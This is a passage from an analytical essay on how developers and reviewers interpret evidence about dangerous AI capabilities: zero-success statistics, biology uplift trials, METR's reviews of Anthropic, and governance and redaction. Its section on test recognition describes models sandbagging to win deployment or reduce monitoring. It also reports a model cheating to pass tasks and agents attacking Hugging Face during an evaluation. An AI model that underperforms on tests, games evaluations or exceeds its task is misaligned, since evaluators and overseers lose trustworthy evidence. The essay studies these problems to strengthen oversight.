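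Suppose the model has the same probability p of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that n failures still allow at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

highest success rate still allowed = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 26%. At any higher rate, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. For a larger number of attempts, n, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n.

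| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still allowed | Chance of seeing only failures if the true rate is one in forty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 40 | 7% | 36% |
| 100 | 3% | 8% |
| 400 | 0.7% | Under 0.01% |

The last column uses the hospital model's original rate, at which ten attempts would probably have shown nothing.

Even a 3% success rate matters when a model can be run many times, because somebody who runs it 1,000 times can expect 30 break-ins. Much lower rates matter too. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that 100 test attempts will all fail, yet an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, a tester needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker will make, or about 584,000 failures if the attacker makes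 10,000 attempts.

These numbers matter most in hacking, where an attacker who fails can quickly try again, and less in a biology laboratory, where one attempt may take a person several weeks.

The formula allows only for luck, so a practice network that the model could not connect to would produce a tiny, meaningless limit.

### The premises of a rule-out claim

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show the least a model is able to do, but not the most. To get from "we saw nothing" to "there is nothing to fear", a developer needs four premises:

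1. The test tasks are good stand-ins for every practical way of causing the harm.
2. The testers brought out the best performance the model is capable of.
3. The model was trying to succeed.
4. Lesser abilities will appear early enough to give warning before the dangerous one does.

The first three support a claim about the model as it is now, and the fourth extends that claim to the next model or to this model after more training.

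Test results may not predict how a model would perform in a real attack, because attackers don't choose their targets from a test set. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, it will probably answer about 60% of similar questions correctly, but its success rate against real networks could be much higher or lower. Testers also have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a language model trained partly on genetic data might identify biological threats that people have missed.

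Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model, if the testers are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. Testers can gain an advantage by working with a version that doesn't refuse requests, or by training the model further on the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state.

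The second premise failed badly in a 2024 case. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several tries. A reader could not have inferred this ability from the original result, and testers have no principled way to know when they have reached a model's limit. To assess misuse, they need to match only what human attackers could get out of the model, but a model acting on its own might use abilities that no person had found.

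The third premise fails if a model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose.

Alert thresholds depend on the fourth premise, which fails if a model's capability jumps past the alert and critical levels at once. This could happen even without new training, if a model that narrowly fails every part of a task picks up what it lacks from material it reads while working.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to find a capability is not strong evidence that the model lacks it. This seems right for a model near the danger level, but too strong for one far below it. A model that cannot write a working ten-line program is very unlikely to be able to shut down a hospital, even if the tests were mediocre. When a model is that far below the danger level, each premise in the argument that it is safe can be somewhat wrong without changing the conclusion.

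In biology, that margin has largely disappeared. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher behind a later laboratory trial explained that companies could once point to models scoring below human experts on biology benchmarks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Developers could no longer use low scores to rule out danger, so they needed to know what people could do with a model's help.

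### Two uplift studies in biology

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early attempt to test whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats. The researchers hoped to develop a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution and further testing. They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. The experts with access to GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

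Participants had up to five hours to answer five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

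The published dispute was about the significance test. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some large differences by luck. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 comparisons, each with a threshold of 0.1%.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and so needed only one test and no correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant without that correction. Marcus added that with only 25 people in each of the four conditions, the lack of a significant result did not show that GPT-4 had no effect.

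He seems right on both points. A correction that reduces false alarms makes misses more likely, and OpenAI itself wrote that misses could be much worse than false alarms in such tests. Some of his other evidence is weaker. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. But if GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have scored that high anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

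An official reading the study in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4 probably helped experts write somewhat better plans. The study did not show that GPT-4 gave no help, or that its help was dangerous. OpenAI did not know how large a gain would matter, and the participants only wrote answers and did not try anything in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS also describes. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance on tasks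 that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success.

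Other results favoured the group with models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

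The trial is more informative about how well novices performed than about how much the models helped. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core tasks. Even allowing for chance, the success rate for people like them was probably below about 13%. A decision-maker could conclude that the models of mid-2025 rarely enabled a beginner to do this work within eight weeks.

She could also conclude that a very large uplift was unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a future trial finding a fivefold uplift would mean the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak was about twice as high. The pooled estimate for mid-2025 models is well below fivefold. The range of the forecasters' biological risk estimates narrowed after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's forecasts.

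But she could not treat the trial as ruling out a moderate uplift, or apply it to trained biologists or newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and more practised users might have got more help. In one respect, though, the work was easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

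Novices benefit much more from models when the work is entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people on such work over extended periods. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). If practical skill is the main thing novices lack, the laboratory trial is much less reassuring about an attacker who can have machines do the manual work. The review also reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks.

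### A model that recognises the test

Hong's participants had good reason to try, and the researchers could reasonably assume that the models were trying to help them. Intelligence analysts often cannot assume such cooperation. Before its nuclear tests of May 1998, India did much of the preparation when it knew American satellites were not overhead. The analysts were watching the right place, but the lack of visible activity misled them.

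The nearest equivalents in AI are evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, and sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms on a test. Either can occur without the other. A model that recognises a test might try harder, as students usually do in exams. Sandbagging undermines tests of ability, but evaluation awareness alone can undermine a test of behaviour, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

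Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes how Anthropic addressed evaluation awareness and sandbagging in its 2026 risk report. In some scenarios its models had recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and the company thought this might be happening more often than its researchers could detect. It also considered that a model might sandbag on its own initiative, either out of reluctance to behave dishonestly or to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. A person might also tell the model to sandbag. In that case the model needs no hidden aims, and an employee eager to launch would have a motive to give the instruction.

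Sandbagging would also invalidate the zero-success calculation, which assumes that attempts are independent. If a model fails 400 attempts because it is holding back, they all fail for the same reason, and the last 399 provide almost no evidence beyond the first.

When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model showed evaluation awareness: it stated that it seemed to be in a test. This happened so often that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model's aims match what its developers intended. Apollo could see the problem because the model mentioned it. If the model had recognised the tests without saying so, the results would have looked better but would have been no more reliable.

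Anthropic's remedies include basing test scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and running them on realistic infrastructure. Another way to counter sandbagging is to train the model further on the dangerous task to reveal its true ability. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, this works only where people have examples to train on, so it can't bring out an attack that nobody has discovered.

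A developer might also argue that its model is not yet capable enough to fool the testers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed limited reliability on complex tasks among the reasons to think its model could not undermine the assessment. But the evidence of limited ability comes from tests, and sandbagging could distort those too. Anthropic discussed that possibility in a separate section.

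Evidence from outside the tests can break this circle. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought several of its supporting claims were weak without more analysis. METR acknowledged that its confidence in its conclusion rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a developer can't collect it before release.

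Finding no incidents is also weak evidence that none occurred if the monitoring has gaps. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. The company then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

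In the best-known cases of misconduct in tests in 2026, models were trying to score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to pass its tasks, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to solve an evaluation. Kumari notes that OpenAI did not explicitly conclude that its models had recognised they were in a test. For now, the possibility of sandbagging (deliberately scoring low) is a reason to give reassuring results less weight, particularly when a launch depends on them, but not to assume that every model with a low score is hiding its abilities.

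### The "cannot rule out" standard

A developer can respond to this uncertainty by adopting a "cannot rule out" standard. It then strengthens safeguards once it can no longer make a good case that a model lacks a dangerous ability, instead of following the usual practice of waiting for tests to show that the model has it.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capability. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said Astra was its first model at that level.

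The precautions therefore began 25 days before the formal designation. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, its staff could have kept using the model for those weeks under controls the company already considered too weak. The July incidents had shown how much could go wrong during internal use.

The later designation makes the August decision look well judged. Other developers will apply the same standard to models that were never dangerous, and they may not find out, because if nothing bad happens after they add safeguards, either the safeguards worked or there was nothing to prevent.

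Unnecessary precautions do harm. Pausing work delays research, including safety research. Filters block legitimate scientific questions along with dangerous ones, and according to the METR post, this problem will grow as models become more useful to scientists. A hospital's security staff may wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in their network.

Biology testing in 2025 shows how hard it is to judge such drawbacks at the time. Once models had overtaken experts on the benchmarks, a developer could no longer use the scores to rule out that its models would help novices build a virus. The trial by Hong and colleagues later suggested that the help was probably modest, so strict filters aimed at novices may have prevented less harm than their designers expected. But the trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, during which four new frontier models came out. A developer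 that waited for the result would have had to release several models without it or release nothing.

OpenAI considers it unacceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding what safeguards are sufficient. That is a good reason not to wait for proof of harm, but it doesn't establish how much precaution is enough. "Cannot rule out" could describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance, which may call for different responses.

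The standard also becomes less useful as tests reach their limits. Several developers now report that their evaluations no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, so the standard does little to distinguish their models. A verbal rating can stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company still rated the risk from automated AI research as "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

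One way to limit the cost is to demand the strongest evidence where a mistake would be hardest to undo. The METR post suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the releases in between. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that still controls the model can tighten its safeguards, so a few months at somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, so it should need much stronger evidence of safety before doing so.

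The post also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Using them early gives developers time to find which harmless requests their filters block and to correct the filters. The filters will then block fewer harmless requests if developers act on a "cannot rule out" finding that later proves mistaken.

It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would end the precaution. For the hospital model, the developer might require an outside team to fail in all 400 attempts against up-to-date software, using the best available tools and a version of the model trained for the task. Even then, the true success rate could be as high as 0.7%, so the developer would have to decide whether to accept that rate from a model that attackers might run thousands of times.

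## Who should interpret the evidence

Whoever interprets the evidence should have technical competence, knowledge of the threat, access to the evidence, and independence from people who gain by release. To decide whether a 0.7% success rate is acceptable, for example, they should know how the testers ran the 400 attempts, how many times a criminal group would be willing to try, and what else people have noticed about the model. They should also be able to recommend a delay without losing anything by it.

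Each requirement guards against a different mistake. A reader without technical competence might mistake GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score on CyberSecEval 2 for the limit of the model's ability. A reader who doesn't know the threat may not realise that a ransomware group already has everything it needs except the code. Without access, a reader can judge only what the developer chose to write down. A reader whose career depends on the launch may accept a separate harmless explanation for every warning sign.

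| Candidate | Technical competence | Knowledge of the threat | Access to evidence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | High | Uneven | Nearly complete | Low |
| Developer's advisory group | High | Depends on its members | What the safety team forwards | Low |
| Board of directors | Usually low | Usually low | Summaries | Can overrule managers, but answers for the company's success |
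| Outside evaluators | High | Uneven | What the developer grants | No share in sales, but they need to be invited back |
| Government institutes | High, with small staffs | Good if other agencies share | Mostly by agreement with developers | No share in sales, but open to political pressure |
| Intelligence analysts | Low on AI models | High | Secret reports on adversaries, little from developers | High towards developers |
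| Domain experts, such as virologists | High in their own field only | High for one kind of harm | Usually extracts | High unless they consult for developers |
| Forecasters | General | General | Mostly public | High |

A developer's safety team can rerun a test the same afternoon and ask the engineer about the borrowed login. But its members work with people who want the launch to go ahead, and they often own shares in the company. This can affect their judgement even if they are honest. In the earlier example, the harmless explanation for a single alert was right about five times in six, so a team that always chose it would look sensible for a long time.

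Intelligence analysts may know that a criminal group has started recruiting people to run AI models, but few of them could tell a weak model from a badly configured test. A virologist reading instructions written by a model can see that they omit a step beginners get wrong, but can't tell whether a better prompt would have produced it. Government institutes come closest to meeting all four requirements in principle, because they can bring together technical staff and secret information about adversaries, but they depend on developers for most of what they see before release.

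No candidate is strong on everything, so several have to work together. But a domain expert who gets only the safety team's summary will tend to miss what the team missed. It would be better to give her the transcripts and have her write down her own interpretation before she sees the team's.

### Who decides inside the developers

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can reverse a decision.

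Anthropic's policy of October 2024 gave the final judgement to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who makes sure that the company follows the policy. They were to keep informed both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and appoint some of the directors. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had internal councils approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. It listed three councils as examples but did not specify which would make the final decision.

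In all three arrangements, the people who weigh the evidence work for the company, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive has a deciding voice. One argument for this is that somebody has to compare the harm of a delay with the harm of missing a danger, and a chief executive knows more than most people about the first. But the chief executive doesn't also have to estimate how likely the danger is. A company could let its chief executive decide whether a 17% chance justifies a delay, while giving someone else the authority to put that estimate in a written record the chief executive cannot edit.

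Few companies have a dedicated executive risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment of twelve developers, gives a median score of 0% on this criterion. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules. The assessors also found it unclear who held final decision or veto rights.

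Those scores measure what companies wrote down, so a developer with an outspoken safety chief and a vague document would score badly. But a manager can ignore an undocumented power to object without breaking any rule. This weakness should be fairly easy to fix, since a company that copied the best governance commitment among its peers on every criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%. That gap was the widest of its kind in the assessment. One explanation the assessors offer is that developers can borrow governance practices from aviation, banking or nuclear power, but still have to invent much of the science of measuring AI risk.

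Putting more in writing carries a legal risk, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear, and a lawyer might well advise the company to promise less.

### A sound conclusion with poor support

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models. In one part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part in May, with access to some unpublished material from Anthropic.

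METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was too weak to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and questions whose framing could affect the replies. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. One person had left a question blank, which Anthropic had counted as a negative answer.

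A single answer can matter in a small survey. If a negative answer meant that the model could not do the work, as seems likely, the mistake also favoured the conclusion Anthropic was defending. An outsider who received only the finished summary could not have caught the mistake.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A reviewer working before the launch would have had less evidence, and might reasonably have asked Anthropic for a better case.

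METR published two versions of its review, one of the document as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It recommends the original, which lets readers see what was wrong before the company corrected it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

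The most important criticism, from METR, was that Anthropic had asked whether a model could automate research but had not considered that models might speed up AI research substantially long before they could do all of it. METR pointed out that this could also lead to catastrophe. Six months later, METR reported finding signs of such an acceleration at Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

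METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff during its second investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, headcounts, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal analyses. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed subjects, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

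The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale so that it can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on this index before and after October 2025, and the later rate was an estimated 1.9 times the earlier one. Put another way, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

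| Estimate of the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

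*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the 1.4 figure and the range from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures are a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, which assumes METR chose the right index and models. METR's overall judgement also covers only well-specified tasks. The index favours work that a computer can check, so progress on open-ended work may have been slower.

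Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR had added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training runs finished between July and October. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. An outsider as competent and independent as METR could therefore have missed the acceleration because the evidence was still inside the company.

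Even with this access, METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks to further progress changed several times as more detailed information arrived. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that result and might have published something different if the investigation had ended after three weeks. The reviewers also disagreed with one another, and they relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. This was probably unavoidable, since few other people understood the data, but some of the interpretation therefore came from the company under review.

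METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of the help came from models working as assistants to human researchers.

The staff reported much bigger gains. In informal polls, people using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the respondents had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR had also discounted a survey that supported a reassuring conclusion, rather than an alarming one like this. That consistency, which readers can check, is some evidence of independence.

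### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research. Second, the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI doing that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

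Anthropic said in November in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the threshold has already been crossed. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion. She had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

The estimate of 1.9 is below 2, but the interval extends well to either side, and the policy's wording matters more than so small a difference. The word "expect" supports Cotra's reading, because METR saw nothing likely to slow progress over the next year. The second condition also requires only a plausible attribution, and METR's 80% estimate seems to provide one.

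Anthropic could reply that the policy refers to overall progress, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The baseline is also open to dispute, because METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had once sustained a faster rate, its recent speedup over that rate would be smaller. If AI supplied only 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Whether that satisfies the policy depends on whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it.

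Cotra also calculates how much AI would have to speed up individual researchers to double the overall rate of progress. Capabilities improve through more training compute and better methods. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If methods had contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. She settles on a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

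Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple economic model, the two matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. For methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra computing power, labour would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to 10 times.

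The calculated figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. The match is weak confirmation, because other reasonable assumptions would have given quite different answers and the calculation starts from the disputed doubling. The calculation does explain how employees could feel ten times as fast while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

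A company may not need an answer before it decides whether to respond. Read loosely as odds, the interval around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. Under the earlier rule, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a response is justified when that chance is above 9%. A company that applied the "cannot rule out" standard to this threshold would already treat it as crossed, and could argue about the baseline afterwards.

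METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the larger assessment, examined Anthropic's August report on the models the company had in mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed their early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration overall. Outsiders who relied on that version would have lost about three months of lead time.

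### What the redactions cost

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's 100-page report, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

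Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, worsening the danger METR was worried about. He said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy.

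Publishing the evidence could give competitors a road map for faster AI development, which would work against the purpose of an early-warning system. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors and the public, but not from a government official with a security clearance, who could check METR's reasoning without publishing any of it. thezvi suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A standing arrangement for access would be better than a subpoena, because it would not depend on a public quarrel.

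Redaction also makes it harder for the public to settle disputes such as the one over the threshold. Anthropic has the evidence but also has a large stake in the answer. Cotra is competent to interpret the evidence and has no obvious stake in Anthropic's sales, but she could not see it. METR's investigators had seen most of the evidence but could not publish their reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

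It isn't obvious which answer would have suited Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares in what could be the largest public offering ever, and investors may like to hear that its models are doubling its rate of progress, while regulators and worried employees may not. An interested party can be biased in either direction, so the reader of a redacted document cannot correct for the bias just by assuming the truth is worse.

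### Evaluators who stay

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It is therefore probably more vulnerable to losing access than to financial pressure. A developer that disliked a finding could offer METR less access next time, without having to censor the finding.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for long periods, are one possible remedy. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow the pace of improvement, and Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish said METR's assessment had begun earlier and was separate from this commitment, but illustrated why such evaluators were a good idea.

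The idea resembles the resident inspectors that Wasil, Smith and colleagues recommended in 2024. Someone who is there all year can notice the pace changing between reports and has time to correct a mistaken first impression, as METR did several times. They can also learn about the borrowed login through casual conversation with staff. Three models existed in October but had not been released, so a resident would have known of the acceleration months before anyone who waited for release.

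Evaluators based permanently at a developer may come to see things as the developer does. Nuclear regulators move their inspectors from plant to plant partly to avoid this. Those inspectors also work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas a developer that has invited evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. Evaluators who need the company's permission to announce that a model has crossed a threshold have little independence, even if they have good access. Developers' pledges to host evaluators will be much more useful if they specify who chooses the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they can make such announcements without permission.

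### The Commission's outside specialists

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and can request access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the Union. This alert is close to an early warning as the term is used here, because the panel can send it before an accident happens.

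The AI Office has too few specialists to cover every danger itself. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total, with separate lots for subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Dividing the work brings in people who know each threat, but it also splits up the evidence, as a clearinghouse does when it sorts reports by type, so somebody in the AI Office has to read the contractors' findings together.

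Few organisations can do this work, and the same ones appear in several roles. METR gives technical assistance to the AI Office, works with the UK AI Security Institute, and receives access and free model use from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. These ties need not compromise its advice, and a rule against them might leave the Commission with hardly anyone competent to hire. The Commission's power to demand access is a better safeguard, because a contractor working under that power does not need to stay on good terms with a developer to see its model.

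The Act mainly concerns models that companies offer on the European market, so it is doubtful that this power extends to models an American developer keeps in-house. METR saw its most important evidence of acceleration in such models.

### How well experts have foreseen AI results

An interpreter also has to judge what is likely to come next, and experts have a poor record of this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally good at predicting world events, to predict results on several AI benchmarks. When it later checked four of these questions, the specialists had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6%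 and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Domain experts and superforecasters were both too cautious, but the domain experts did better. Superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before, which may make their forecasts less accurate when the rate of change is itself changing.

The Institute's 2025 study of biological risk revealed a more worrying forecasting error. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect a model to do so until after 2030, but later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025.

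The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about when the warning sign would appear. Their conditional forecast was still useful because they had said what such a result would mean before anyone had a reason to explain it away. A developer could do the same with its own tests. If the safety team, two outside specialists and a government analyst all wrote down in January what one break-in in forty attempts would imply, a manager would find it much harder to call that result a fluke in June.

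Conditional forecasts can also be mistaken. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025 suggests that an AI's ability to answer virology questions may help novices less than the experts had assumed. Experts expected the test result later than it came, but they may also have overestimated the harm it would lead to, so raising every estimate of danger to correct the first error would be a mistake.

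People who work closely on AI have also made wrong predictions. thezvi reports that METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR changed its mind when it saw the internal data. For judging what models can already do, access to current results is probably more valuable than forecasting skill. Forecasters are more useful for estimating what people are likely to do with a capability, which neither the developer nor its tests can measure.

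## Why early signals are dismissed

METR changed its mind about Anthropic when it saw the data, but many people fit new evidence to what they already believe. In the hospital example, one analyst had all three reports but dismissed them because she had a reasonable excuse for each. Histories of missed warnings describe at least five ways this happens.

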